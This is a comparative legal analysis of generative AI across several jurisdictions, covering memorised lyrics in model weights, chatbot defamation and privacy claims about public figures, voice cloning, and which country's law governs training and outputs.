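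Copyright doesn't protect facts, so the Lyon newspaper couldn't object if a chatbot told readers in its own words that Odile Marrenby's bakery failed in 2011, though Marrenby herself might be able to under the GDPR. But rewording doesn't automatically make an answer lawful, and Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to this use.

A publisher also has a right to control who makes its articles available to the public. Szpunar thinks the chatbot generally infringes this right if an article's expression is systematically recognisable in the answers to relevant questions.

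*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the one example that Like Company gave the Hungarian court. Its website had reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article mentioned no pool, and one of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. An answer with mostly invented details is a poor substitute for the article, and Szpunar thought this one probably didn't infringe.

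Where an answer does infringe, Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to counter such use credibly and effectively. Cornelißen notes that the opinion doesn't specify the measures, and suggests limits on the length of borrowed passages or an automatic comparison with the original.

Under Szpunar's approach, a good filter could protect a provider from liability for its model's answers, but a Munich court could still hold the provider liable for a song the model had memorised.

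### American and Japanese views

American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The US Copyright Office reasoned in its 2025 report that whether a model's weights count as a copy depends on whether they have retained substantial protected expression from the work. If they have, the Office saw a strong argument that copying the weights also copies the work. The report is influential but doesn't bind judges.

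American judges have reached different results on this question. In 2023 Judge Chhabria dismissed the claim that Meta's language models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books, calling it "nonsensical". In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let a group of artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contained copies of their works. The artists had quoted Stability's chief executive, who said that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. At that stage the judge had to accept the artists' allegations as true. The executive exaggerated greatly, but his statement was evidence of storage that Getty had not relied on in its London case about the same family of models.

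Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find the American statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful on this question. They think that, under current law, courts will most likely take a practical approach and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract from the model. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI developers, including Meta and Anthropic, but was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

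If the weights are an infringing copy, an American court may order their destruction. It may also order the destruction of articles that can be used to make infringing copies, and a rightholder could argue that this covers a model which prints infringing lyrics, even if its weights are not a copy. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models when it sued in 2023. Judges have discretion over this remedy, and a court would probably hesitate to destroy a general-purpose model over a small amount of memorised text.

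Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in its 2024 guidance that a trained model is normally not a copy of the works it was trained on, so a rightholder can't demand its disposal. But if a model is highly likely to generate material similar to a training work, the work's creative expression may remain in the model. The model could then count as a reproduction, and a court might order the company to dispose of it. This is also only guidance, and Japanese courts may decide differently.

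These tests give different results for the same model. Suppose someone simply asks a chatbot for the chorus of "Lanterns on the Weir", and it produces the chorus in one of 100 attempts.

| Who proposed the test | When the weights contain a copy | The chorus at one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Regional Court, in the Suno case | The weights retain at least part of the work's content, as shown by open-ended prompts | Probably a copy |
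| High Court in London | The weights store or reproduce the work | Unclear, since Getty didn't rely on memorised photographs |
| US Copyright Office | The weights retain substantial protected expression | Probably a copy |
| Lemley and Cooper | It is straightforward to extract the work | Probably not a copy |
| Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs | The model generates similar material with high probability | Probably not a copy |

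In the Suno case, one matching output for each work was enough, even if it took as many as 176 identical prompts to get it. A developer that cut the chance of its model reproducing the chorus from 90% to 1% would have made real progress under the Japanese test, but in Munich the songwriter's collecting society could keep repeating the prompt until the chorus appeared.

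## How do the rules on public figures differ?

A public figure is someone whose office, work or fame gives the public a legitimate interest in information about them. Politicians are the clearest case, but actors, company heads and activists often count too. American law makes public figures a formal category with its own standard of proof, while courts in Europe and Japan treat a public role as one factor among several.

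In an invented example, a court convicted the politician Ines Falkmar of tax fraud in 2006 and fined her. She is now a member of parliament seeking re-election. A chatbot accurately tells one user about the conviction and the fine, but falsely tells another that she also spent two years in prison.

Whether Falkmar can do anything about the true answer depends on whether a country's law protects all true statements or also considers their age and relevance. Countries also differ on who must prove that the false answer is false and whether the company must have been at fault. A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false claim even if nobody was careless, while an American politician seeking damages has to prove what someone at the company knew.

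### From a search link to an answer in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) developed its rules in cases about search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González complained that a search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of his property to pay social security debts. The court held that he could ask Google to delist the notices, even though they were lawful and the newspaper could keep them online. As a rule, a person's privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding such a page by name, unless the person's role in public life justifies keeping the link. Odile Marrenby, who has an old bankruptcy and no public role, is in much the same position as Costeja, but Falkmar is not.

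*GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) is closer to Falkmar's case. Four people had asked Google to delist pages about them. The pages included reports of criminal proceedings and a satirical photomontage, which European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) describes. The operative part of the judgment, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-136/17*, classes reports of a prosecution or conviction as data about criminal offences, which EU law protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. A search engine can keep a link to sensitive data only if the link is strictly necessary for the freedom of information of people searching for the name.

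For criminal cases, the search engine must consider the seriousness of the offence, how the case ended, how much time has passed and the person's role in public life. Even if it keeps the link, it must arrange the results so that the person's current legal position comes first. A report of an acquittal should therefore appear above a report of the arrest.

Two cases that the English High Court decided together in 2018, under the EU rules of the time, show how much depends on the person. Both claimants were businessmen with old convictions who wanted Google to delist reports about them. The judge refused the request of the one who was still in a similar business and had shown no remorse, but ordered Google to delist reports about the other, who had expressed remorse and changed his line of work.

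In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two managers of investment companies said that articles criticising their business contained false claims. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), a person requesting delisting has to prove that the information, or a part "which is not of minor importance", is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and don't first have to win a case against the publisher. If the evidence is good enough, Google must delist the page, but it doesn't have to investigate the claim itself. If the inaccuracy isn't obvious, Google can refuse, and the person can go to a regulator or a court.

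The CJEU has not decided how these rules apply to a chatbot. The case for applying them is strong, because the court in *Google Spain* was partly concerned that searching for a name gives anyone a structured profile of the person, and a chatbot writes that profile out in full. Delisting also has a fairly close equivalent in an output filter, which likewise hides a fact without deleting it.

The burden of proof transfers less well from search engines to chatbots. A search engine's operator has no special knowledge of whether a linked article is true. But if a chatbot adds a prison sentence that appears in none of its sources, its operator can check the answer against them, while Falkmar would have to prove that something never happened. A court could reasonably expect more from a chatbot's operator than the CJEU expected from Google as a search engine. If the answer comes only from the model's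 weights, however, the operator may have no source to check.

The duty to put the current legal position first would be useful for chatbots too. If an appeal court had overturned Falkmar's conviction, an answer that mentioned only the conviction would be hard to defend, even though it was true.

### German rulings on false AI statements

German courts have dealt with false AI statements under personality rights, without using the right to erasure. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled on a post by xAI's chatbot Grok, which had told a user on X that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from federal funds (LG Hamburg, 2025). Campact denied receiving any state money. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to provide evidence for it, and it offered none. The court rejected the idea that readers discount what an AI writes, noting that Grok described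 its own answers as fact-based. It also held that xAI had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on Grok's account.

The Munich Regional Court went into more detail in LG München I (2026), a ruling of 28 May. When people searched for a publishing house, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, then answered that the publisher was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and cited a law firm's warning about a different business.

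Google argued that the links showed readers where the information came from and let them check it. The court answered that a newspaper's headline can mislead people who read nothing else, and that the publisher is liable for it. It also distinguished AI Overviews from ordinary search results. People need search engines to use the internet, so German courts have excused search engines from checking what they link to, but people can manage without the summaries.

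The judges also pointed out that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since none of the linked websites had made the claims. This is a persuasive argument for holding the operator responsible, at least for claims its system invents. The court did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form.

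SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that switching off the particular answer wasn't enough, because the system might generate something similar again. To comply, an operator therefore has to control future answers however they are worded, which a filter for exact phrases can't do. Google has said it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

Other German courts have been more lenient, though on different legal questions. According to SKW Schwarz, a Berlin court held in June 2026 that Google did not itself use the trademarks of branded perfumes when its AI Overview recommended cheap imitations. The overview's text had stayed close to the search results. Heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes a case in which doctors failed to get an injunction over a medical summary because the error wasn't serious enough in context. The court did not decide whether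 the summary was Google's own statement.

None of these claimants was a politician, and Campact and the publisher relied on the personality rights of organisations. But the Munich court applied a general German rule that people usually have to tolerate true statements of fact, even harmful ones, but need not tolerate false ones. Under that rule, Falkmar would probably win an order against the prison claim and lose on the fine. If a court treats an answer as the company's own speech, the company faces more legal risk when the answer is false, but it can also claim freedom of expression when the answer is true. Falkmar could therefore be worse off over the conviction than if the chatbot had only given a link.

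### Actual malice in the United States

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official can't recover damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. The Court later extended this rule to other public figures. Lawyers call the standard "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite. Private people usually have to prove only negligence.

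This standard applies however old Falkmar's conviction is. In 1971 the Court applied it to a newspaper column that called a Senate candidate a former small-time bootlegger, reasoning that a criminal charge is always relevant to a candidate's fitness for office, no matter how long ago the events were. If the statement is true, Falkmar has no defamation claim. A privacy claim would be little stronger, since the First Amendment strongly protects the publication of true information from public court records.

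To show actual malice, a plaintiff suing an organisation has to prove the state of mind of the particular people responsible for the publication. This is hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody at the company writes its statements or reads them before the user does.

The radio host Mark Walters was the first to take such a case to judgment in the US. When the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The suit did not mention him. Walters sued OpenAI. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the Georgia court first refused to dismiss his claim, then ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after the two sides exchanged evidence.

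The court ruled for OpenAI for three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had proved neither negligence nor actual malice, and he had shown no damage (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it made mistakes. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

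That reasoning on negligence could protect many developers, but the rest of the ruling depends on facts that were unusually weak for Walters. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and didn't believe the answer. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that Walters admitted he had suffered no harm, and that he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Falkmar could do better on two of the three grounds if voters had believed the prison claim and turned against her, but she would still have to prove actual malice.

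The activist Robby Starbuck is trying to prove it against Google. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including that he had been convicted of assault and that several women had accused him of sexual abuse. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and decide only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

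One of Starbuck's two theories of actual malice is that Google deliberately built its AI to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. His evidence is that the chatbot allegedly said so, as Calvert (2026) recounts in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had gathered evidence. It seems very weak, because a language model is not a reliable source on its makers' motives, and Starbuck's own case depends on this one having made false statements.

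The other theory is more promising. Starbuck had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and he wrote to Google twice in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the false claims and reached people who could have stopped them, continued publication might show that Google knew the claims were false or was reckless about their truth. Google could still answer that it tried to fix the problem and failed, or that the later statements were new inventions. For example, a letter saying that Falkmar never went to prison would not warn the company that its chatbot might next accuse her of bribery.

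Other American cases have resolved little. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended in a settlement that made him an adviser to the company. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026 without considering the defamation claim, and Yam News, a Taiwanese outlet, had found no later ruling by mid-November. If the state court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the case would be a useful test of negligence, because the company claims large business losses and would not have to prove actual malice.

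### Japan's two tests

Japan's Supreme Court has considered old arrests in two leading cases about the internet. In one, a man had been fined for paying a child for sex, and a search for his name and prefecture still led to reports of his arrest more than five years later. The court held in January 2017 that a search engine has to remove such results only if the person's interest in privacy *clearly* outweighs the reasons for showing them. The factors include the nature of the fact, how widely the results spread it, the harm, the person's social position and influence, and how circumstances have changed since. The man lost because his offence was still a matter of public interest.

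In June 2022 the Supreme Court was more generous to a man who had been arrested in 2012, and later fined, for entering the changing room of a women's bath at an inn. Several tweets about the arrest remained online, although the news reports they linked to had gone. A lower court had required the man's privacy interest to clearly outweigh the interest in keeping the tweets available, as in the search engine case. The Supreme Court dropped the word "clearly" from that test for Twitter and ordered the tweets removed. About eight years had passed, the conviction had lost its legal effect, and the man held no public position.

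It is unclear which test applies to chatbots. The stricter test for search engines rested partly on the idea that a company's choice of results is expressive, and partly on search engines' role in helping people find information online. A chatbot's answer is more clearly expressive than a list of links, but the Munich court pointed out that people can use the internet without AI summaries, which counts against giving chatbots a search engine's privileges.

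The choice may not matter for Falkmar. In a 1994 case about a book that revealed a man's old conviction, Japan's Supreme Court said that publishing such a fact is not unlawful if the person holds or seeks elected office and the fact helps people judge their fitness for it. The true answer about Falkmar fits that description closely. If the speaker gave the false answer, Japanese defamation law would usually require it to prove that the important parts were true or that it had good reason to believe them. The Supreme Court has not explained how a company could have good reason to believe a sentence that its model invented.

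### News reporting, reputation and heroes in China

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects reputation but makes an exception for news reporting and "supervision by public opinion", which means public criticism of those in power. Under Article 1025, people who report or criticize in the public interest are not liable for harming someone's reputation unless they fabricate or distort facts, use insulting language, or fail to take reasonable care over seriously inaccurate material from others. Article 1028 lets a person demand that a media outlet correct or delete inaccurate reports. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a media outlet, or whether answering a user's question counts as supervision by public opinion.

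The best-known Chinese case on the right to be forgotten predates the Civil Code. Ren Jiayu worked in management education and had briefly worked with Taoshi, a company with a poor reputation. When people searched for his name on Baidu, China's largest search engine, it suggested related searches that connected him with Taoshi. Ren said he had lost work as a result. In 2015 a Beijing appeal court refused to order Baidu to remove the suggestions. It found no right to be forgotten in Chinese law, and reasoned that his recent employment history was relevant to future students and clients. The Personal Information Protection Law now gives people in Ren's position a right to deletion, so a court might decide the case differently today.

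China protects dead heroes more strictly than living politicians. Article 185 of the Civil Code imposes liability for harming the name, likeness, reputation or honour of heroes and martyrs if this also harms the public interest, and serious cases have been a crime since 2021. That year a court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison for posts that questioned the official death toll of a border clash with India. A model's account of a dead soldier could therefore create liability in China. In the US, a family usually can't sue for defamation of a dead relative, and the GDPR doesn't cover dead people.

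China's civil service law bars people with criminal convictions from government jobs, so suppose Falkmar is a former official who lost her post over the fraud. If she objects to the true answer, it is unclear whether the public interest in news reporting would give the developer a legal basis to keep using the information. The false answer would probably harm her reputation unlawfully, but she may also have to show fault, as the Hangzhou Internet Court required in a case about a chatbot that gave a user wrong information about a university. Fault would be easier to show if the provider had ignored her complaint. Chinese providers filter political content heavily, so the model might refuse to discuss her at all.

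### Brazil's rejection of a right to be forgotten

In 2004 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo showed a programme about the 1958 murder of Aída Curi, a young woman, in Rio de Janeiro. Her brothers sued, arguing that the family had a right not to relive the crime after so many years. In February 2021 the Supreme Federal Court ruled against them. It held that the constitution does not allow a right to stop the publication of true, lawfully obtained facts merely because time has passed. Courts can still deal with abuses case by case, especially to protect honour, image, privacy and personal data.

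This leaves some room for delisting. In 2018, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, which has the final say on federal statutes, ordered search engines to stop linking a prosecutor's name to old reports of alleged fraud in a judicial entrance exam. People could still find the reports through other searches. The court reconsidered the case after the Curi ruling and kept its order in 2022, reasoning that delisting differs from a right to be forgotten because the information stays online.

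The true answer about Falkmar is probably lawful in Brazil, since her main argument is the passage of time and her conviction matters to voters. She could challenge the false answer as an attack on her honour. A platform can often insist on a court order before removing another person's defamatory post, but a chatbot's operator would struggle to argue that its model's answer is someone else's content.

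### One conviction in five places

No top court in any of the five places has ruled on a chatbot's statement about a politician's past, so the outcomes below are inferences. The inference about how American law treats the true statement is the best supported, because it follows from a long line of cases about newspapers and broadcasters.

| Place | "A court fined her in 2006" (true) | "She spent two years in prison" (false) | Closest decided law |
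|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably stays while she is in politics | Probably removable; German courts can order the company to stop | CJEU rulings on search links; German rulings on AI statements about organisations |
| US | Stays | Damages only if she proves actual malice | Supreme Court rulings on the press; one trial judgment on ChatGPT |
| Japan | Probably stays | Probably unlawful, unless the company had good reason to believe it | Supreme Court rulings on a book, search results and tweets |
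| China | Unsettled | Probably removable, particularly after a complaint | Civil Code; lower-court rulings |
| Brazil | Probably stays | Probably removable as an attack on her honour | Supreme Federal Court ruling on a television programme |

The false detail has to matter. If the chatbot had said that the court fined her in March instead of May, she would probably lose everywhere. A prison term changes what a reader thinks of her, so it should count as a serious error.

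The results depend more on Falkmar's career than on the wording. If she had left politics in 2010 and now ran a garden centre, her case for removing the true answer would be much stronger in the EU and somewhat stronger in Japan, but would barely change in the US. A developer that suppresses the conviction for European users therefore has to track whether she returns to politics, because that would renew the public's interest in it.

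None of the rulings on AI statements required a company to change a model's weights. The courts considered what readers saw, and a company can comply by controlling the model's answers. The crudest way is to block a person's name entirely.

### Voices and faces

A country that lets people state facts about Falkmar may still stop them from copying her voice. Claims under publicity or personality rights don't depend on whether anything false was said. Famous people benefit most from these rights because their voices help sell products.

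American publicity law comes mainly from the states. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her voice, although Ford had permission to use the song. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under state law against Lovo, a company they accused of selling AI clones of their voices.

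Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, can also apply to the model itself. It makes a company liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. That covers a model fine-tuned to sing like the singer of "Lanterns on the Weir". It probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that can imitate her along with thousands of others, because imitating her isn't its primary purpose.

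Courts elsewhere have reached similar results with older law. In August 2025, a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos. Japan's Supreme Court recognised a publicity right in 2012, in a case about photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady, but limited it to uses that mainly exploit a person's power to attract customers. Brazilian courts award damages for the unauthorised commercial use of someone's image without requiring proof of harm.

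China has gone furthest in connecting these rights to training. Its Civil Code bans using technology to forge a person's likeness and extends similar protection to voices. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings a software company had used to build a text-to-speech product. The company had obtained the recordings from the business that owned their copyright. The court held that this copyright didn't include permission to create an AI version of her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. A developer can therefore need a speaker's consent even when it has licensed the copyright in the recordings.

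Politicians have less control than performers when others use their voices for satire or criticism. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it under the First Amendment. If someone cloned Falkmar's voice to make her joke about her tax fraud, an American court would probably protect the recording if it was obviously a parody. A realistic recording in which she confessed to a second fraud would be much harder to defend, and she could also sue for defamation.

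## Whose law applies when a model is trained in one country and used in another?

Ines Falkmar and Odile Marrenby have better claims in some countries than in others, so it matters which country's law governs a model, and often more than one country's law does. Suppose a California company copies web pages from a server in France, trains a model on them in Osaka and stores the weights in Frankfurt. A London firm then downloads the weights, and someone in Lyon asks the California company's chatbot about Marrenby. Each of these five acts can fall under a different law.

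Which country's copyright law applies generally depends on where someone makes or uses a copy. Whether the GDPR applies depends mainly on where the company is established and whose data it handles, so moving the computers to another country makes much less difference than it does under copyright law.

| Act | Place | Data protection | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting pages | France and California | GDPR, if the company has a relevant EU office or serves people in the EU | American law; French law too if part of the copying happens in France |
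| Training | Osaka | GDPR on the same conditions | Japanese law |
| Storing weights | Frankfurt | GDPR on the same conditions, if the weights contain personal data | German law, if the weights contain a copy |
| Downloading weights | London | UK GDPR, if the weights contain personal data | British law on copying and importing |
| Answering a user | Lyon | GDPR | French law, if the answer reproduces a work |

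### Data protection follows people and markets

Article 3 of the GDPR requires a company with an office or subsidiary in the EU to follow the regulation when it processes personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this connection between the processing and the establishment broadly. In *Google Spain*, Google ran its search engine from the US, but the court held that EU data protection law applied because Google's Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising shown alongside the results.

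The GDPR also covers a company with no EU establishment if its processing relates to offering goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Those people do not have to be EU citizens.

The California company therefore can't avoid the GDPR by training in Osaka if it offers its chatbot in France. The case may be less clear if a developer with no EU office trains a model for American customers and enters the European market a year later. It could argue that the training had nothing to do with offering a service in the EU, but the model's answers to French users would still fall under the GDPR.

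It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to a developer that only posts its weights online, since a website isn't covered merely because Europeans can visit it. A company in Lyon that downloads and runs the weights is responsible for its own use whether or not the developer is covered.

China's Personal Information Protection Law similarly covers the handling of personal information in China, and handling abroad if the purpose is to provide products or services to people in China or to analyse or assess their behaviour. Other Chinese laws and regulations can add to that list. Foreign companies that fall under the law must appoint a representative in China. If they violate citizens' rights, the cyberspace regulator can restrict or ban others from giving them personal information.

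In 2023 the Guangzhou Internet Court applied China's Personal Information Protection Law to a French hotel group that had shared a Chinese customer's details more widely than the booking required. China's Interim Measures on generative AI have a narrower reach than that law, but the authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks them.

### Can one country order removal everywhere?

In 2015 the French regulator, CNIL, told Google to delist pages on every version of its search engine, including google.com. Google removed links only from its European versions. It later offered to hide them from anyone searching from the complainant's country, whichever version they used. CNIL rejected the offer and imposed a fine of €100,000, according to EUbusiness.

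CNIL had a practical point, because a right to delisting does little if people can avoid it by typing a different address. But worldwide delisting would apply French law to what someone in Brazil can find. Advocate General Szpunar, who later advised on the *Like Company* case, disagreed with CNIL in January 2019. As Covington's *EU Advocate General Right to Be Forgotten Is Limited to EU* (2019) explains, he wanted to balance data protection against other rights, including access to information, and thought delisting should not affect searches made outside the EU.

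The Court of Justice largely agreed in *Google v CNIL* that September. Google had to delist across all the EU versions and prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the links another way. The court held that EU law neither required nor prohibited worldwide delisting, so a national authority could weigh the competing rights by its own country's standards and order it where appropriate. France's highest administrative court nevertheless annulled CNIL's fine in March 2020, because no French legislation gave CNIL the power to order worldwide delisting.

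The Court of Justice decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* nine days after *Google v CNIL*. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "corrupt oaf". The court held that the EU's e-commerce directive didn't stop an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove the comment worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order could also cover posts with essentially the same content, provided Facebook didn't have to assess each one afresh.

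*Google v CNIL* suggests that a company would normally have to hide a true but old fact only from users in the EU. If a chatbot falsely said that someone had been to prison, a court might order the company to stop the claim worldwide. That order could be hard to carry out. Facebook could search for near-identical copies of the insult in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, but a chatbot may word the prison claim differently each time.

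Falkmar would also struggle to enforce a worldwide order in the US. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts can't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the claimant would also have won under American law. Falkmar would therefore probably have to prove actual malice.

### Clearview AI and the limits of enforcement

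Claiming jurisdiction over a company is much easier than making it obey. Clearview AI, an American company, built its face recognition system on scraped photographs. It had no office in the EU, so European authorities claimed jurisdiction mainly under the GDPR's rule about monitoring people's behaviour.

In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete data about people in their countries. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It had apparently paid none of these fines by October 2025, when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

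The British case has also moved slowly. The UK regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and the parties were still arguing about the regulator's jurisdiction more than three years later. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back.

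American courts traditionally don't enforce other countries' fines, and Clearview had no European subsidiary whose assets the authorities could seize. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

Clearview also argued in British Columbia that it couldn't tell which photographs showed residents of the province. An AI developer would have at least as much trouble following an order to remove information about everyone in France from a model's weights.

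Most AI developers are easier to pressure than Clearview, because they want European customers. When Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about a month later with more privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the Garante that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the Garante ordered a block. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and blocking the service didn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

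### Why training abroad usually escapes local copyright

Territoriality, the principle that a country's law governs only acts sufficiently linked to it, is much stricter in copyright. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) separates the question of whether a court can hear a case from that of which country's law it should apply.

When an Austrian photographer sued a German website in Austria, the Austrian court could hear the claim because people in Austria could open the site, but only for damage in Austria. Under EU rules, courts apply the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. If the songwriter behind "Lanterns on the Weir" relies on French copyright, she has to identify something done in France that French copyright restricts.

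Quintais borrows an example from the law professor Alexander Peukert in which a company does all its copying and training in Japan, ignores European opt-outs and then offers the model in the EU. Even if a European court agreed to hear the case, it would judge the training under Japanese law, which probably allows it. Offering the model in the EU involves no further mining, so it doesn't breach the EU's data mining rules.

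Developers may find it difficult to keep every relevant act outside Europe. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, Quintais argues that a developer should respect EU opt-outs if any part of the mining has a clear link to the EU, and gives web scraping as the most obvious example. Someone then has to establish where the scraping took place. Content delivery networks keep copies of the same page on servers in many countries, so a developer in California might receive a French lyrics page from a machine in Virginia. In a different context, the Court of Justice has refused to base jurisdiction on a server of "uncertain location".

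Training abroad also doesn't protect later acts, such as storing weights that contain the chorus in Frankfurt. Answers are even harder to move offshore, because users receive them wherever they are. EU law hasn't settled whether a service has to target a country before that country's copyright applies. According to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, Szpunar suggested in an earlier case about television streaming that it might be enough that people in the EU can reach the content.

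### The EU's condition for entering its market

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the model when it enters the market. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' right to opt out of data mining. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, applies this requirement to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the copyright-relevant acts behind its training took place. The stated reason is that nobody should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards. The law firm Freshfields describes the apparent aim as preventing a "race to the bottom".

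The duty has applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* notes that the amendment postponing other parts of the Act didn't change this date. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. The songwriter can't sue under these provisions, but she can complain to the Commission's AI Office.

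Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, whose final version appeared in July 2025. Signatories to its copyright chapter commit to:

- adopting a copyright policy for every general-purpose model they place on the EU market
- collecting only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web, and avoiding known piracy sites
- respecting robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs
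- taking reasonable technical steps against infringing output
- giving rightholders a contact point for complaints

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code became weaker during drafting. Under the third draft, signatories were to make reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that could lead to repeated infringing output, while the final version focuses on the output itself. The final version also omits the third draft's measure on material that someone else had crawled. The omission matters because organisations that only assemble datasets, such as LAION, don't provide general-purpose models and so have no copyright duties under the AI Act.

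### Does this export EU copyright law?

Some lawyers defend the recital as an ordinary condition for selling a product. Wolters Kluwer's post attributes the phrase "market entry requirement" to Giuseppe Abbamonte. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further and argue that the recital gives EU copyright directives direct effect against companies outside the EU.

Quintais rejects both positions. Recitals explain a law but can't create duties, and Article 53(1)(c) itself contains nothing about training abroad. It requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't govern copying in Japan. On this reading, a developer that trained lawfully in Osaka has nothing to correct, and fining it for breaking rules that never applied to it would be odd. The Lisbon Council published his 2025 paper with project funding from Meta and Google, but he had already made the same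 argument in the earlier post.

In *Infringing AI* (2024), Rosati treats data mining as one step in developing and offering a model. She argues that EU law can apply to the whole process if the copying is essential to the training and the developer then offers the model in the EU. Quintais replies that copyright law treats copying a work and offering a finished model as separate acts. His objection seems right for infringement claims. Almost any product sold in Europe depends on something done elsewhere, so Rosati's test would leave little of the territoriality principle, under which a country's copyright law covers only acts done in that country.

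The market-entry argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the foreign training being an infringement. The EU already attaches conditions to how companies make or test goods abroad. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a marketing ban could apply to cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals outside the EU, if the company used the results to show that the product was safe for the European market. However, that ban was in the binding text of the cosmetics regulation, while the AI Act's binding text is ambiguous on the point that the recital makes clear.

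A court could still use the recital to resolve the ambiguity. If a provider could satisfy Article 53(1)(c) by training in Japan or the US, the opt-out would matter little for the many models trained outside Europe, which the recital was meant to prevent. Quintais would answer that this reading goes beyond interpretation and changes the territorial scope of copyright.

Even if the Commission's view prevails, the songwriter doesn't gain a copyright claim over the training in Japan. The provider might owe a fine, or have to change its policy for future models, while her lyrics stay in the current model's weights.

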